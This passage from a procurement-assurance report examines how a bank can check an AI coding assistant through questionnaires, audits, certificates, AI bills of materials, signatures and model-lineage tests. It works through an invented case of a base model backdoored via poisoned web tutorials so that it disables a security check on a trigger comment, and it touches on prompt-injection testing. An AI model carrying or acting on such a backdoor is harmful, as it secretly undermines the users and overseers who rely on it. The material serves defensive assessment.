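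A newer and much larger survey has similar weaknesses. *State of Third-Party Risk Assessments 2026* (2026) reports the Ponemon Institute's survey of 1,465 practitioners, conducted for ProcessUnity, which sells software for assessing suppliers. About 53% believed their assessments were effective, but only 49% measured their effectiveness. Ninety percent had suffered at least one breach or security incident through a supplier in the previous year.

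In the 2020 survey, only 9% reported a breach through a supplier over two or three years, though another 30% preferred not to answer. Supplier attacks have become more common since then, but probably not by enough to explain the difference between this figure and ProcessUnity's. ProcessUnity's question covered security incidents as well as breaches, so the two surveys probably measured different things.

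ProcessUnity treats the high rate of incidents as a sign that confidence in assessments is misplaced. Its strongest evidence is that 66% of organisations with more than 10,000 employees thought their assessments were effective, compared with 40% of smaller ones, yet nearly the same share of each group had suffered an incident (89% of the larger organisations and 92% of the smaller ones). However, large organisations tend to have more suppliers and so more chances of an incident, which means their assessments might still be preventing some.

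In the survey, 64% of large organisations said a typical assessment took at least four months. The vendor could retrain its model or change hosts in that time, and the bank would approve a product that no longer matched the vendor's answers. Each answer about the model should therefore include the model version and a date.

### When answers do predict trouble

The best evidence in favour of questionnaires comes from insurance. Companies applying for cyber insurance answer questions about their security, and the insurer later learns which of them had an incident. In *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023), the insurance broker and consultancy Marsh McLennan matched clients' answers to its self-assessment with claims from November 2020 to November 2021. It also counted clients' reports of events that caused no insured loss.

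For each question, Marsh McLennan divided the rate of such events among companies that answered no by the rate among companies that answered yes. A ratio of 1 means the answer had no connection with later events, and a higher ratio means companies that answered yes had fewer of them. The highest ratio, 5.58, was for a question about whether the company's tools automatically enforced secure settings on its systems. The ratio for fixing serious software vulnerabilities within a week was 2.19.

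Some answers, then, are informative, but a buyer learns little from a yes that almost every company gives, even when the question has a high score. About 96% of companies said yes to the question about secure settings. If that share holds for the companies in the claims comparison, a company that said yes was only about 15% less likely than average to have an event, while one that said no was nearly five times as likely as average. The high score comes almost entirely from the few companies that said no. A yes was more informative on the question about fixing serious vulnerabilities within a week. Only 24% of companies claimed to do this, and their risk was roughly half the average.

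The results for multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, show why wording matters. Marsh McLennan asked separately whether companies required it for remote access, for administrators' accounts and for their most sensitive systems. The individual answers scored between 0.84 and 1.25, so none revealed much on its own. Companies that said yes to all three scored 1.44. A company that requires multi-factor authentication in only one place can truthfully say it uses it, but attackers can still get in elsewhere.

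Marsh McLennan's later work also supports asking how fully a control is in place, which a yes-or-no question would miss. *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control*, its announcement of a 2025 report, says that each additional 25% of a company's computers covered by attack-detection software was associated with a further 10% fall in the likelihood of a breach. Companies that regularly rehearsed their response to a breach were 13% less likely to suffer a serious event, although rehearsals mostly prepare people for the aftermath. Marsh McLennan suggests that planning encourages better security generally, but well-run companies may simply rehearse more.

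That problem affects all of these figures, because Marsh McLennan considered each control separately and companies with one good control often have others. The scores therefore don't show how much any single control would help. This matters less to a buyer than to the company itself, because an answer can be a useful sign of a well-run supplier even if the control it describes does very little.

The figures connect companies' answers about conventional security with attacks on those same companies, so they cannot support a conclusion about models. If an assistant leaves permission checks out of a customer's code, its vendor would not normally file a claim, and none of the questions covered that kind of failure.

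### Whether a penalty makes answers more honest

Suppliers often have less reason than insurance applicants to answer questions carefully. An insurer can often cancel a policy or refuse to pay if the applicant gave a false answer about something important, but a vendor that gives a wrong answer on a bank's questionnaire may lose nothing, especially if the contract doesn't mention the questionnaire.

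Marsh McLennan's data can't show whether insurance answers are more accurate for this reason, though that is a reasonable expectation. A test would need similar companies to answer the same questions with and without a penalty. Applicants also have an incentive to exaggerate, because good answers help them obtain cover and a lower price. They benefit immediately and face the penalty only if an incident happens and the insurer investigates.

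A penalty for false answers doesn't make a badly worded question more useful. The separate questions about multi-factor authentication revealed little even though insurance was at stake, and a company could have answered every one truthfully. A penalty also can't make a vendor report a flaw it has never noticed. At most, a bank can expect binding answers to make the vendor more careful in reporting what it already knows, and perhaps to make it look something up before answering.

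### How much a clean form should reassure

An invented example shows how to weigh a form with no reported problems. Suppose that 5% of vendors are unsound, meaning that they have some serious weakness the bank would want to know about. Suppose also that 90% of sound vendors return a clean form, and that 80% of unsound vendors do too, because they exaggerate, misunderstand the questions or don't know about the weakness. Out of 1,000 vendors, the results would be:

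| | Clean form | Problem reported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound vendors | 855 | 95 | 950 |
| Unsound vendors | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| All vendors | 895 | 105 | 1,000 |

Of the 895 vendors with clean forms, 40 are unsound, or about 4.5%. The bank started with a 5% chance that the vendor was unsound, so a clean form barely changes its estimate. A reported problem is more informative. Of the 105 vendors that report one, 10 are unsound, or about 9.5%, nearly double the starting figure. Even so, most vendors that report a problem are sound, and a bank that rejected all of them would mainly be penalising sound vendors for answering candidly.

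The 5% matters less here than the gap between 90% and 80%. If the bank asked for evidence that was harder to produce, so that 70% of sound vendors and only 20% of unsound ones could answer well, a good answer would reduce the chance that a vendor is unsound from 5% to about 1.5%. However, 285 sound vendors would fail to produce the evidence, and the bank would have to follow up with them or lose some good products.

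A form with 300 questions of the original kind may carry little more information about the vendor's honesty than a form with 30, because one person at the vendor often fills in the whole form, with the same knowledge and the same wish to win the contract. If ten clean answers were independent, and each had the same small effect as the clean form, together they would bring 5% down to about 1.6%. But one person's answers are far from independent. Marsh McLennan warns against multiplying its scores for a similar reason.

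If vendors don't know about the weakness, sound and unsound vendors will return clean forms at the same rate. The chance that a vendor's model has the weakness then stays at exactly 5%, however many questions the bank asks about whether it exists.

### What SOC 2 and the ISO standards examine

Certificates and audit reports are meant to solve part of this problem by bringing in someone who does not work for the vendor. A SOC 2 report covers security and, if the company chooses, its controls over availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The company describes its own system and controls, and accountants then examine them. A SOC 2 report is not a certification, as the Journal of Accountancy points out, though companies often call themselves "SOC 2 certified". It contains the accountants' opinion and details of their tests, so the bank has to read it to learn what they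 concluded.

"Processing integrity" concerns whether a system processes data completely, accurately and as the company intended. It is not a guarantee that the assistant's code is correct. An accountant could confirm that the assistant received each request, produced an answer and recorded it properly, without judging whether the answer contained a security flaw.

To hold an ISO 27001 certificate, a company must identify its information security risks, decide how to deal with them and check that its methods work. An outside body audits whether it does so. The company must also write a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it has adopted and explains why it left out any others. The bank should ask for this statement and for the scope of the certificate, since a vendor can certify one office or service without including the team that trains its models.

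ISO 42001, published in 2023, applies the same approach to AI. A company must assign responsibility for its AI systems, assess their risks and possible effects on people, and keep improving how it manages them. This makes it more likely that the vendor has considered what could go wrong. But ISO 42001 doesn't set a maximum number of unsafe outputs for a model. A company could meet the standard after finding a flaw, recording it and accepting the risk, or without ever finding the flaw.

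More firms are becoming able to issue these certificates. In July, O'Bannon (2026) reported one example in *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard*. The certificates cover how an organisation works rather than any particular model.

The SOC 2 criteria may soon address AI more directly. The AICPA, the professional body that sets them, has proposed changes and is taking comments until mid-January, according to the Journal of Accountancy. KPMG expects the new criteria to cover emerging technologies, including AI. That should make it harder for a vendor to leave its models out of its system description, although an examination of controls still wouldn't test what a model does.

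### Certificates that include tests of the product

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) runs AIUC-1, a newer standard for AI agents, meaning systems that can take actions as well as produce text. Schellman, the first audit firm accredited to assess companies against it, sells assessments against both AIUC-1 and ISO 42001. It describes AIUC-1 as technical testing of a product's safeguards and ISO 42001 as more concerned with managing risk.

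The accounting firm KPMG holds both certificates. Its ISO 42001 certificate covers how the firm manages AI, while its AIUC-1 certificate covers a single product, aIQ Capture. KPMG (2026) says the product went through more than 900 technical tests, including tests for invented facts and for prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that the AI reads.

For the bank, a certificate like this would be better evidence of behaviour than anything in a SOC 2 report, because someone has run the product and observed what it did. The bank would still need to know how many tests the product failed, how the vendor responded, and whether the tests used the current version of the model. It also can't tell from the total of 900 how many tests resembled its own work. An assistant could resist every hidden instruction in the set and still leave out permission checks in an old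 in-house framework that no outside tester has seen.

AIUC also has a financial interest in how certified products behave. Fortune (2025) reported that the company was building insurance for AI agents alongside its audits and certificates. An insurer that certifies a dangerous product may have to pay for the damage, whereas an ordinary auditor usually does not. But the insurer also earns money by certifying and insuring more products. AIUC's insurance claims could eventually show which test results predict real losses, as Marsh McLennan's records did for security controls, but that would take years of incidents and fairly stable products.

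The AICPA has since joined AIUC in piloting a joint certification, Bramwell (2026) reported in October in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*. The two organisations describe it as the first comprehensive independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents. They expect a full launch in early 2027, so a bank buying an assistant now is unlikely to receive a certificate.

### The Delve dispute

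An outside examination is useful only if the examiner does the work. Delve, which reportedly handled LiteLLM's earlier certification, sold software and support for obtaining SOC 2 reports, ISO 27001 certificates and similar documents, and promised to make the process fast. In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused it of helping hundreds of clients obtain reports without the examiner doing that work.

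In *Delve*, DeepDelver (2026) alleged that the company Delve wrote auditors' conclusions before any auditor had examined the client, and gave clients ready-made minutes of board meetings that never took place. According to DeepDelver, the audit firms simply approved what Delve sent them. DeepDelver, who worked for one of Delve's clients, also described receiving a public web page that listed the client's security measures before the client had done any of the work, including some measures that never existed.

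Part of the evidence was a leaked spreadsheet linking to clients' draft reports. *The Delve Scandal*, a blog post by another compliance company, Captain Compliance, describes the allegation that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports used identical templates.

Delve denied the accusations. TechInformed reported that Delve said it did not conduct audits and that independent, licensed auditors issued the final reports. Inc. wrote that Delve attributed the similarities to standard industry templates. In a video on 3 April, the founders called the posts a "coordinated smear campaign" that relied on fabricated claims and selected screenshots, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026).

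The next day, Delve confirmed that it had parted ways with Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed it, and Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, apologised. UDLAP, a Mexican university, quotes him in a summary of TechCrunch's reporting as admitting that Delve "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards. Delve removed some audit firms from its network and offered clients free new audits and security tests. It intended to continue operating, according to a timeline by Infinity Compliance. An apology for growing too fast isn't an admission of fraud, and neither the apology nor the denial settles whether the auditors did the testing described in their reports.

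Delve's explanation about templates is partly reasonable, because SOC 2 reports follow a common structure and companies that use the same cloud services often have similar controls. It would not explain matches in the parts that should differ between clients. In Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, Tim Kindem of the AICPA explains that identical risk assessments, sample sizes and testing procedures across clients can mean that an auditor did not respond to each client's own risks. Such work does not meet professional standards. The article doesn't mention Delve, but it describes concern about audit firms that rely too heavily on outside platforms.

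The AICPA responded by telling the accountants who review other firms' work that reading a single SOC 2 file is often not enough. If they see warning signs, such as an implausibly fast audit, they may compare about five engagements from different partners. In February, before the accusations against Delve became public, the Journal of Accountancy had warned about large numbers of reports that auditors signed within days or weeks.

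A buyer can use the same method. One copied report may look normal, but a bank with hundreds of suppliers probably has several reports from the same auditor and can compare them. It can also check that the auditor is licensed and that the report covers the right product and a recent period. It should check whether the report leaves out any of the vendor's own suppliers, because a SOC 2 report may exclude the company that hosts the model. A report that lists a few failed tests may be more reassuring than one that lists none, because it suggests that the auditor actually tested the controls.

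Many buyers do less than this. A legal commentary on Mondaq notes that organisations may accept SOC 2 reports without examining their scope or method, though it says the conduct alleged against Delve is probably unusual. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that rely on a flawed certificate may face the legal and regulatory consequences.

### What they offer in the three test cases

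Yes-or-no forms and certificates can't reveal the missing permission checks in test case A, but a request for test results might lead the bank to them indirectly. If the vendor sends its full list of tests, the bank's engineers may notice that none of them involved older frameworks or checked for missing permissions. The engineers would then know that the vendor hasn't tested for the flaw, though not that it exists.

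In test case B, security questions and a SOC 2 report cover tampering at the vendor but not at the base model's developer, and even at the vendor they can miss a backdoor already in place. If the vendor tightened its security in June, a good report for the following year would not rule out a backdoor planted in May. AIUC-1 testing could find a backdoor with an obvious trigger, but an attacker can choose a trigger that ordinary tests are unlikely to contain.

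Good questions help most in test case C. If the bank asks only whether the vendor tests its models for safety, the vendor can truthfully say yes and leave out the test in which fine-tuning weakened the model's refusals. A request for every safety result before and after fine-tuning would force the vendor to disclose that result, refuse to answer or give a false answer. Direct questions also help with the base model's identity. Cursor could leave Kimi out of a launch announcement, but a customer who asked a vendor which base model it used would notice if the reply didn't name one.

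Vendors have ordinary reasons for keeping test results private, so a refusal does not prove that something is wrong. The bank can still treat it as missing evidence and limit what the assistant may do until the bank has better evidence. A false answer is harder to detect, but if other evidence later contradicts it, the bank will at least have the answer in writing, with a date and a version number.

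## Bills of materials and signatures: establishing which model was supplied

Suppose the vendor tells the bank in writing the name and version of its base model. The bank needs a way to check that answer, and a record it can search if a problem with the model is reported later. Buyers of conventional software use signatures for the first purpose and bills of materials for the second, and both practices are spreading to AI.

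### What a list of components is good for

In December 2021 the public learned of a severe flaw in Log4j, a library that Java programs use to write their logs. Anyone who could get a vulnerable program to log a particular string, for instance by typing it into a login form, could make the program run code of their choosing. Installing a corrected version was fairly easy, but finding every copy was hard because Log4j was often nested inside other components, and many organisations had no record that they used it.

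An organisation with an SBOM for each product could search for Log4j and the affected version numbers. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with partners in more than a dozen other countries, describes an SBOM as a nested inventory in which each component can have its own list of components. A search therefore also covers parts the buyer didn't knowingly choose. Software can also match the list against security advisories. The 2026 edition adds a hash for each component, so a buyer can identify the exact file as well as its name.

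The search needs both an SBOM that lists the versions in use and an advisory that lists the versions with a flaw. Before anyone reported the Log4j flaw, someone reading an accurate SBOM had no reason to worry about Log4j. Similarly, there is no advisory for a harmful model behaviour that nobody has noticed. Even after someone notices it, the bank may have nowhere to look it up, because public vulnerability databases mainly cover software packages. They are unlikely to have an entry for a model that omits permission checks in old frameworks.

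Most SBOMs use one of two formats, SPDX or CycloneDX. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) reports that organisations often prefer SPDX for tracking licences and origins, and CycloneDX for managing vulnerabilities. Both now have fields for AI. The group that extended SPDX considered 103 possible fields and adopted 36. It made only a few of these compulsory, chosen partly because real projects were likely to have the information already. This makes the format easier to adopt, but a valid AIBOM can omit the information that was hardest to obtain.

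### The G7 elements for AI

In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements*, which sorts the elements into seven clusters.

The metadata cluster describes the bill itself, including who wrote it, when and with what tool. System-level properties cover the whole product, including its components, the outside services it calls and what happens to users' data. The models cluster identifies each model and describes how its producers trained it, and the datasets cluster gives the equivalent information for the data. The infrastructure cluster covers the software and hardware that run the system. The security properties cluster includes protective measures, certificates and links to lists of known vulnerabilities. The last cluster, key performance indicators, holds measurements such as uptime and resistance to attack.

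Five of the entries matter most to the bank, and lineage is the most useful of them. It appears only as an example under "model description", beside the model's capabilities and limitations. Lineage covers any earlier model that the producer fine-tuned, or distilled by training a new model to imitate its outputs. A vendor could fill in the description with capabilities alone and never mention the base model, so the bank should ask for lineage as a separate entry, with a version number.

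The hash ties the bill to an exact file. If the bill's author has no access to the file, the guidance is to mark the hash as unknown, which is better than making up a value. A vendor whose product calls a model on the developer's own servers will usually have to do this, so its customers won't have the entry that would identify the model precisely. The bank's vendor, however, has its own file and can compute a hash. If the hosting company then quantises the weights, the quantised file will have a different hash, so the bank should ask for that one too.

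Training properties cover the methods the producers used, such as instruction tuning or reinforcement learning, and the entry can be just a link to a document. If the bank knows only that a vendor used reinforcement learning, it still does not know what the training rewarded. Cursor's engineers had to correct unwanted behaviors that appeared during reinforcement learning, and an entry that named the method would not have revealed them.

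Dataset provenance covers where the data came from and how its producers collected, cleaned and labelled it. "Public web pages, filtered for quality" would be a reasonable entry, but it could describe a poisoned dataset as accurately as a clean one.

Security metrics come closest to evidence of behaviour, since a vendor would include results from tests of resistance to manipulation there. The working group does not require particular tests or set a pass mark, so the vendor chooses which results to include.

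The whole document is voluntary. The working group also considered an element for the system's degree of autonomy. It acknowledged that this element could help assess the damage from a compromise, but left it out, noting that countries may deal with autonomy in other ways. The omission is a serious gap for the bank because a backdoored assistant that runs commands can do far more harm than one that only suggests code, so the bank will have to add the element itself.

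The working group acknowledges that a bill of materials is not sufficient by itself and that organisations must connect it to tools such as vulnerability scanners and security advisories. ANSSI's *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), the French agency's notice of the document, lists faster response to vulnerabilities and breaches as a benefit. The claim is sensible, but it concerns what happens after someone has found the problem.

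### A true bill for a model with a backdoor

A bill may reveal little before then, as an invented example shows. A company called Northlake trains an open-weight model, Heron 2, partly on public web pages. These include hundreds of coding tutorials published by an attacker. The model learns from them to switch off a security check whenever a file contains a certain comment. Nobody at Northlake, the vendor or the host knows this.

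The vendor fine-tunes Heron 2, calls the result CodeHelper 3.2 and accurately fills in a bill of materials for the bank. At the bank's request, it adds a correct hash of the base model.

| Entry | Vendor's answer | Use once someone finds the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Model name and version | CodeHelper 3.2 | Identifies the product to suspend |
| Producers | The vendor; Northlake for the base model | The bank knows whose announcements to follow |
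| Lineage | Fine-tuned from Heron 2, release of 4 March | Connects the assistant to a warning about Heron 2 |
| Hash of the base weights | Matches the value Northlake published | Confirms that the vendor started with the affected release |
| Hash of the fine-tuned weights | Computed before the vendor sent the file to its host | Helps confirm later that the host has replaced the file |
| Training properties | Fine-tuning on examples, then reinforcement learning on coding tasks | Very little |
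| Dataset provenance, base model | Public web pages, filtered for quality | Points investigators to the web data and to other models trained on it |
| Dataset provenance, fine-tuning | 400,000 code changes under open licences | Gives investigators a second place to look |
| Security metrics | Resisted 96% of hidden instructions in the vendor's tests | None |
| Known vulnerabilities | None | None until someone updates it |

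A reviewer who read this bill in June would have no reason to reject the assistant. In September a researcher reports the backdoor in the March release of Heron 2. The bank searches its bills for Heron 2 and finds it listed for CodeHelper and for a document-search product from a different vendor. It can restrict both that afternoon. Without the lineage entry, the bank would have known the assistant only as CodeHelper, a name that no warning would have included.

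The match is less conclusive than it would be for Log4j. A program with an affected copy of the library contains the flawed code, even if it never uses that code dangerously, but a fine-tuned descendant of Heron 2 may no longer respond to the trigger. Since planted behaviour can survive fine-tuning, the bank should assume at first that its assistant still responds. It can then test the assistant directly, which is much easier once the trigger is public, because an engineer only has to put the comment in a file and see what the assistant does.

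### How complete the bills are

Public model pages give some idea of how much of this information exists. In July, *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) reported on a snapshot of 2,942,466 models on Hugging Face. The researchers kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads and ran a free tool from OWASP, a software security organisation, on each one. The tool reads a model's page, writes an AIBOM in CycloneDX format and scores it out of 100. It bases the score on how many expected fields contain something and deducts points if important ones are missing.

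| Category | Maximum points | Average share of the points earned |
|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 20 | 100% |
| Metadata | 20 | 40% |
| Basic identification, including licence | 20 | 81.75% |
| Model card | 30 | 19.51% |
| Links to outside sources | 10 | 68.02% |

The mean score was 54.31, and no bill scored higher than 68.7. Every bill earned the full 20 points for the four required fields, but these fields contain no information about the model. They give the name and version of the bill's format, a serial number and the version of the bill.

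The low figure for model cards matters more. Publishers use a model card to describe a model's purpose, data and limitations, so readers would look there for warnings about its behaviour. Erfan and colleagues found technical limitations in 16.74% of the bills and a safety-risk assessment in 9.76%. Nearly every bill had a description of the model, but only 211 (0.22%) had a description that went beyond placeholder text.

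Some of these gaps probably come from the tool. The fields for intended use and training information were empty in all 97,940 bills, and it is hard to believe that no publisher wrote anything on either subject. Erfan and colleagues warn that the tool's extraction methods may affect which fields appear. The 19.51% figure therefore reflects both what publishers wrote and what the tool found. It also comes from public pages, and a vendor might prepare a better bill for a paying customer.

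Automatically generated bills have gaps because the tools mostly copy from model cards. If the publisher left something out, or put it in a section the tool does not read, the field stays empty. *ES-Trace* (Xu, Wang and Tan, 2026) cites an earlier study that traced 99.18% of the missing fields in its generated bills to these two causes. It also reports that, for the open model OLMo 2, the OWASP tool found the link to the model's technical paper but marked energy consumption as missing, although the paper gives the figure.

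Reading the documents that a model card links to recovers a good deal of missing information. Xu and colleagues scored 26 models that can write code on how much their publishers disclosed about ethical sourcing, which includes licensing, privacy and working conditions. The average score rose from 1.77 out of 5 for the model card alone to 2.82 when they also read the linked documents. However, some of those documents described a different version or even a different model. A field may therefore be empty even though the information is public, or filled with information about another release.

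*Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which SBOM generators often gave different results for the same software, so the choice of tool matters too. A high score also doesn't guarantee that whoever published the model's page has first-hand knowledge of the model. Many of the 269 top-scoring models in the Hugging Face study were compressed or redistributed versions of well-known models, so the publisher may not have trained the model.

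The bank should ask the vendor to write the bill of materials itself rather than run a generator over a public page. It should also ask the vendor to explain every blank, since "we never received this from Northlake" and "we prefer not to say" call for different responses.

### What a signature proves

Radanliev and colleagues warn that an attacker can falsify an unsigned AIBOM, and the same is true of an unsigned model file. To sign a file, the publisher computes its hash and combines it with a private key, a secret number only the publisher should have. Anyone with the corresponding public key can then check that the signature matches the hash and that the hash matches the file. If both checks succeed, the file has not changed since someone with the private key signed it.

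In the bank's supply chain, signatures are useful whenever a file changes hands. The vendor can check that its copy of Heron 2 is the one Northlake released, and the host can check that it received the vendor's fine-tuned file intact. If the host then quantises the weights, the vendor's signature no longer matches, so the host should sign the new file and record which one it came from. The bank never receives any of these files, so it has to rely on the vendor and the host to run the checks and report the results, unless the contract gives it another way to confirm them.

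The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group describes a signature on a bill of materials as assurance that the named party signed the information and that nobody changed it afterwards. The information could still have been wrong when that party signed it, just as LiteLLM's valid signature in October covered a malicious build.

### Signed training records

A signed training record shows what a model was made from, which a signature on the finished file does not. *TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025) proposes one way to make such a record. The developer hashes and signs each dataset, the training code and the settings. After training, it signs the weights and links them to those earlier signatures. An investigator can then trace the weights back to the materials that produced them. This is especially valuable for models because nobody can check a model by rebuilding it.

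Such a record would reveal any change to a dataset between its approval and the start of training, because the hashes would not match. It would also let the developer find every model trained with a program that later turned out to have a serious flaw. According to Safronov and colleagues, SPDX and CycloneDX could list datasets and models but did not tie a model's weights to particular data in a way that others could verify.

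Safronov and colleagues also say their system helps against poisoned data, but a hash can reveal a change only if someone computed it before the change. The attacker's tutorials were already among the web pages when Northlake collected them, so every check on Heron 2 would pass. Safronov and colleagues caution that "trusted" in their system does not mean "secure".

An employee who controls the training computers could also train on one dataset and sign a record that names another. Erfan and colleagues summarise several research systems that try to make this harder. AIBoMGen creates the signed bill during training rather than afterwards. Laminator and AICert use special hardware so that the evidence does not rest on the developer's word alone. Atlas combines protected hardware with a log designed to expose later changes. If one of these systems worked perfectly, it would prove that Northlake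 trained Heron 2 using the process and data it described, including the tutorials.

### How Cursor's base model came to light

Signatures and records help only if the vendor provides them. Cursor launched Composer 2 on 19 March 2026 without naming Kimi K2.5 as its base. VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* reports that within hours a developer known as Fynn sent Cursor's traffic through a program that displays the contents of each request, and found a model name that included "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317". Fynn concluded that Composer 2 was Kimi K2.5 with added reinforcement learning (RL), and Cursor soon confirmed the connection to Kimi.

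The discovery depended on Cursor carelessly leaving the model's name unchanged, when, as Fynn joked, it could at least have renamed it. A label is generally weak evidence of which model was supplied, because whoever runs the server can choose any name. The previous version, Composer 1.5, had blocked this kind of inspection, and Cursor quickly blocked it again, so a customer who tried the same thing a few weeks earlier or later would probably have learned nothing.

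Moonshot, which developed Kimi, said that Cursor had used the model through an authorised commercial partnership, but the omission still had consequences for customers. Some have rules about suppliers in particular countries and could not apply them to a developer they did not know about. In a thread called *Share your experience with Composer 2!*, a user on Cursor's forum quoted a licence clause that requires products with more than 100 million monthly users or 20 million dollars in monthly revenue to prominently display the Kimi name. VentureBeat wrote that Cursor may not have met this requirement at first. It is unclear whether the commercial partnership changed the requirement.

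Cursor named Kimi K2.5 in the technical report it published after the launch. Bills of materials are well suited to this kind of gap because the vendor already knows the missing fact. Cursor would have needed to give only the model's name and version in a lineage entry. But a customer would have had to request the bill, since even the G7 elements, which came out two months later, do not require anyone to supply one.

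### Testing a model's ancestry from its weights

Researchers have developed tests that can infer a model's ancestry, which are useful when a vendor won't name its base model or the bank doubts the name given. Some of these tests compare the weights of two models. They work because fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, while models trained separately have very different weights even if they share a design.

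*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a free tool of this kind. It reads a small sample of the suspect model's weights and compares them with the values at the same positions in 37 well-known base models. One of its measures gives a score close to 1 when two sets of weights line up and close to 0 when they are unrelated. A compressed copy of Mistral 7B scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

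The tool identified the right parent for all 13 models in its main test and raised no false alarms in 107 comparisons with wrong candidates. These results are encouraging, but the test was small. A tool that missed one parent in five would still find all 13 about 5% of the time, and a tool with a false-alarm rate of nearly 3% would raise none in 107 comparisons about as often. Bin Adil and Aamir excluded two difficult cases from the score. The tool found no match for a model whose makers had added layers, and it returned no verdict on a compressed copy in a format it could only partly read.

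A similarity score means little without scores for unrelated models. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between patterns in the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied deriving its model from Alibaba's. Bin Adil and Aamir recall that people argued over the number for days until someone compared it with the range for unrelated models, roughly 0.3 to 0.7.

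These tests can also fail to distinguish closely related models. A model fine-tuned from one version of Mistral 7B may match two versions equally well. If only one release of a base model contained a backdoor, the bank might learn which model family its assistant came from but not whether it came from the affected release. A vendor that wanted to hide the base model could also rearrange the weights without changing the model's behaviour, which defeats three of the tool's four measures.

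Weight tests cannot detect distillation, because the new model copies the old one's answers and none of its weights. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026), which compares seven lineage tests on small models, therefore counts distilled models as unrelated to the models they imitate. That definition suits a dispute about copied files but is less useful to the bank, because a model that learns to imitate a flawed one may learn the flaw too.

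### Testing ancestry from outputs

The bank does not have the assistant's weights, so it would need a test that uses only outputs. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a fairly simple one. The tester gives the suspect model and its supposed parent many varied prompts and counts how often their outputs match. Any two capable models will agree fairly often, so the tester also measures how often the suspect agrees with several unrelated models. If the suspect agrees with the supposed parent significantly more often than with any of the others, that is evidence that it was derived from that parent.

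*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) checks whether a model is related to a known one by looking for shared mistakes on multiple-choice questions. Shared mistakes are better evidence of a common origin than shared correct answers, just as they are better evidence that one student copied from another. The method starts with 3,000 questions and selects 40 that the known model answers wrongly and confidently, even when the options appear in a different order. It also drops questions on which an unrelated model tends to make the same mistake. In one example, a close relative of the known model gave the same answer as it did to 39 of the 40 questions, while an unrelated model did so for 10.

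Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 770 pairs of models, 98 of them related. With false alarms set at 1% of the unrelated pairs, it detected 87.8% of the related pairs, while four earlier methods detected between 7% and 19%. Much of that gap came from differences in how the models received their prompts. When every model received plain prompts without the usual chat formatting, the best earlier method detected 81.6%, compared with 89.8% for the new one. The new method also worked well when the suspect model had extra instructions or a document search attached, as a finished product often does.

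Suppose the bank thinks there is a 5% chance that the vendor has named the wrong base model. Given these error rates, a match with the named model would lower that chance to less than 0.1%, while a failed match would raise it to about 30%. A failed match is therefore a good reason to ask the vendor more questions, but a missed detection is still a more likely explanation than a false statement by the vendor.

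Searching for an unnamed base model is riskier. If the bank compared the assistant with 30 candidates, 29 of them unrelated, and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 25%. The bank would need a second kind of evidence before accusing anyone. Zhang and colleagues say their method should not be the only basis for deciding where a model came from.

The published error rates may also be too favourable for a product like the bank's. The models in the study had at most 14 billion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights, while Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion. Cursor's extra training was heavier than an ordinary fine-tune. The study's questions came from a test of general knowledge, and a coding assistant may refuse them or answer badly. The Decoder reports that, according to Cursor's co-founder, Composer 2 learned only from code and would not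 help with taxes or poems. The study also assumed that nobody was trying to evade the test, but a vendor that knew the method could train its model to answer such questions differently.

### What the bank gains in each test case

A bill of materials cannot describe the missing permission checks in test case A, because nobody knows about them. If the fault came from the base model and affected common frameworks too, another company might discover it and issue a warning, which the bank would then find through the lineage entry. Other companies would not discover a fault that appears only in the bank's own framework. Lineage can still help the bank before it buys, by showing whether two competing assistants share a base model.

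In test case B, a signature check would catch an attacker who replaced the vendor's file on its way to the host, but not a backdoor that was already in the file. A signed training record could expose an employee who secretly added a dataset, unless the employee also controlled the record. Finding a backdoor in a correctly identified model requires separate scanning and testing. Once someone has found it, the lineage entry and the base model's hash are the most useful entries in the bill of materials.

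In test case C, how much a bill of materials helps depends on which fact the vendor left out. If the vendor left out the name of the base model, a bill with a separate lineage entry forces it to give the name, leave a visible blank or write something false, and an ancestry test may expose a false answer. The bill helps much less if the missing fact is the internal test that showed weaker refusals after fine-tuning, because the vendor could enter its good result on hidden instructions under security metrics, omit the bad result on refusals, and still fill in every G7 element.

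## Reading the developer's safety reports and outside evaluations

Once the bank knows that its assistant descends from Heron 2, it can read what the developer and outside testers have published about how that model behaves. These documents provide more direct evidence of behavior than a certificate or a bill of materials does, because they report results from running the model. But each result applies to one version of the model under one set of conditions, and the assistant's version and conditions may both be different.

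### Model cards and system cards

Model cards often report test results as well as a model's purpose, data and limitations. Google traces the idea to the 2019 paper *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, which treated the cards as "nutrition labels" for AI. A system card is usually longer and also covers the safeguards around the model, such as filters and monitoring, and the dangers the developer considered before release. Developers use both names loosely, so a buyer should judge each document by its contents.

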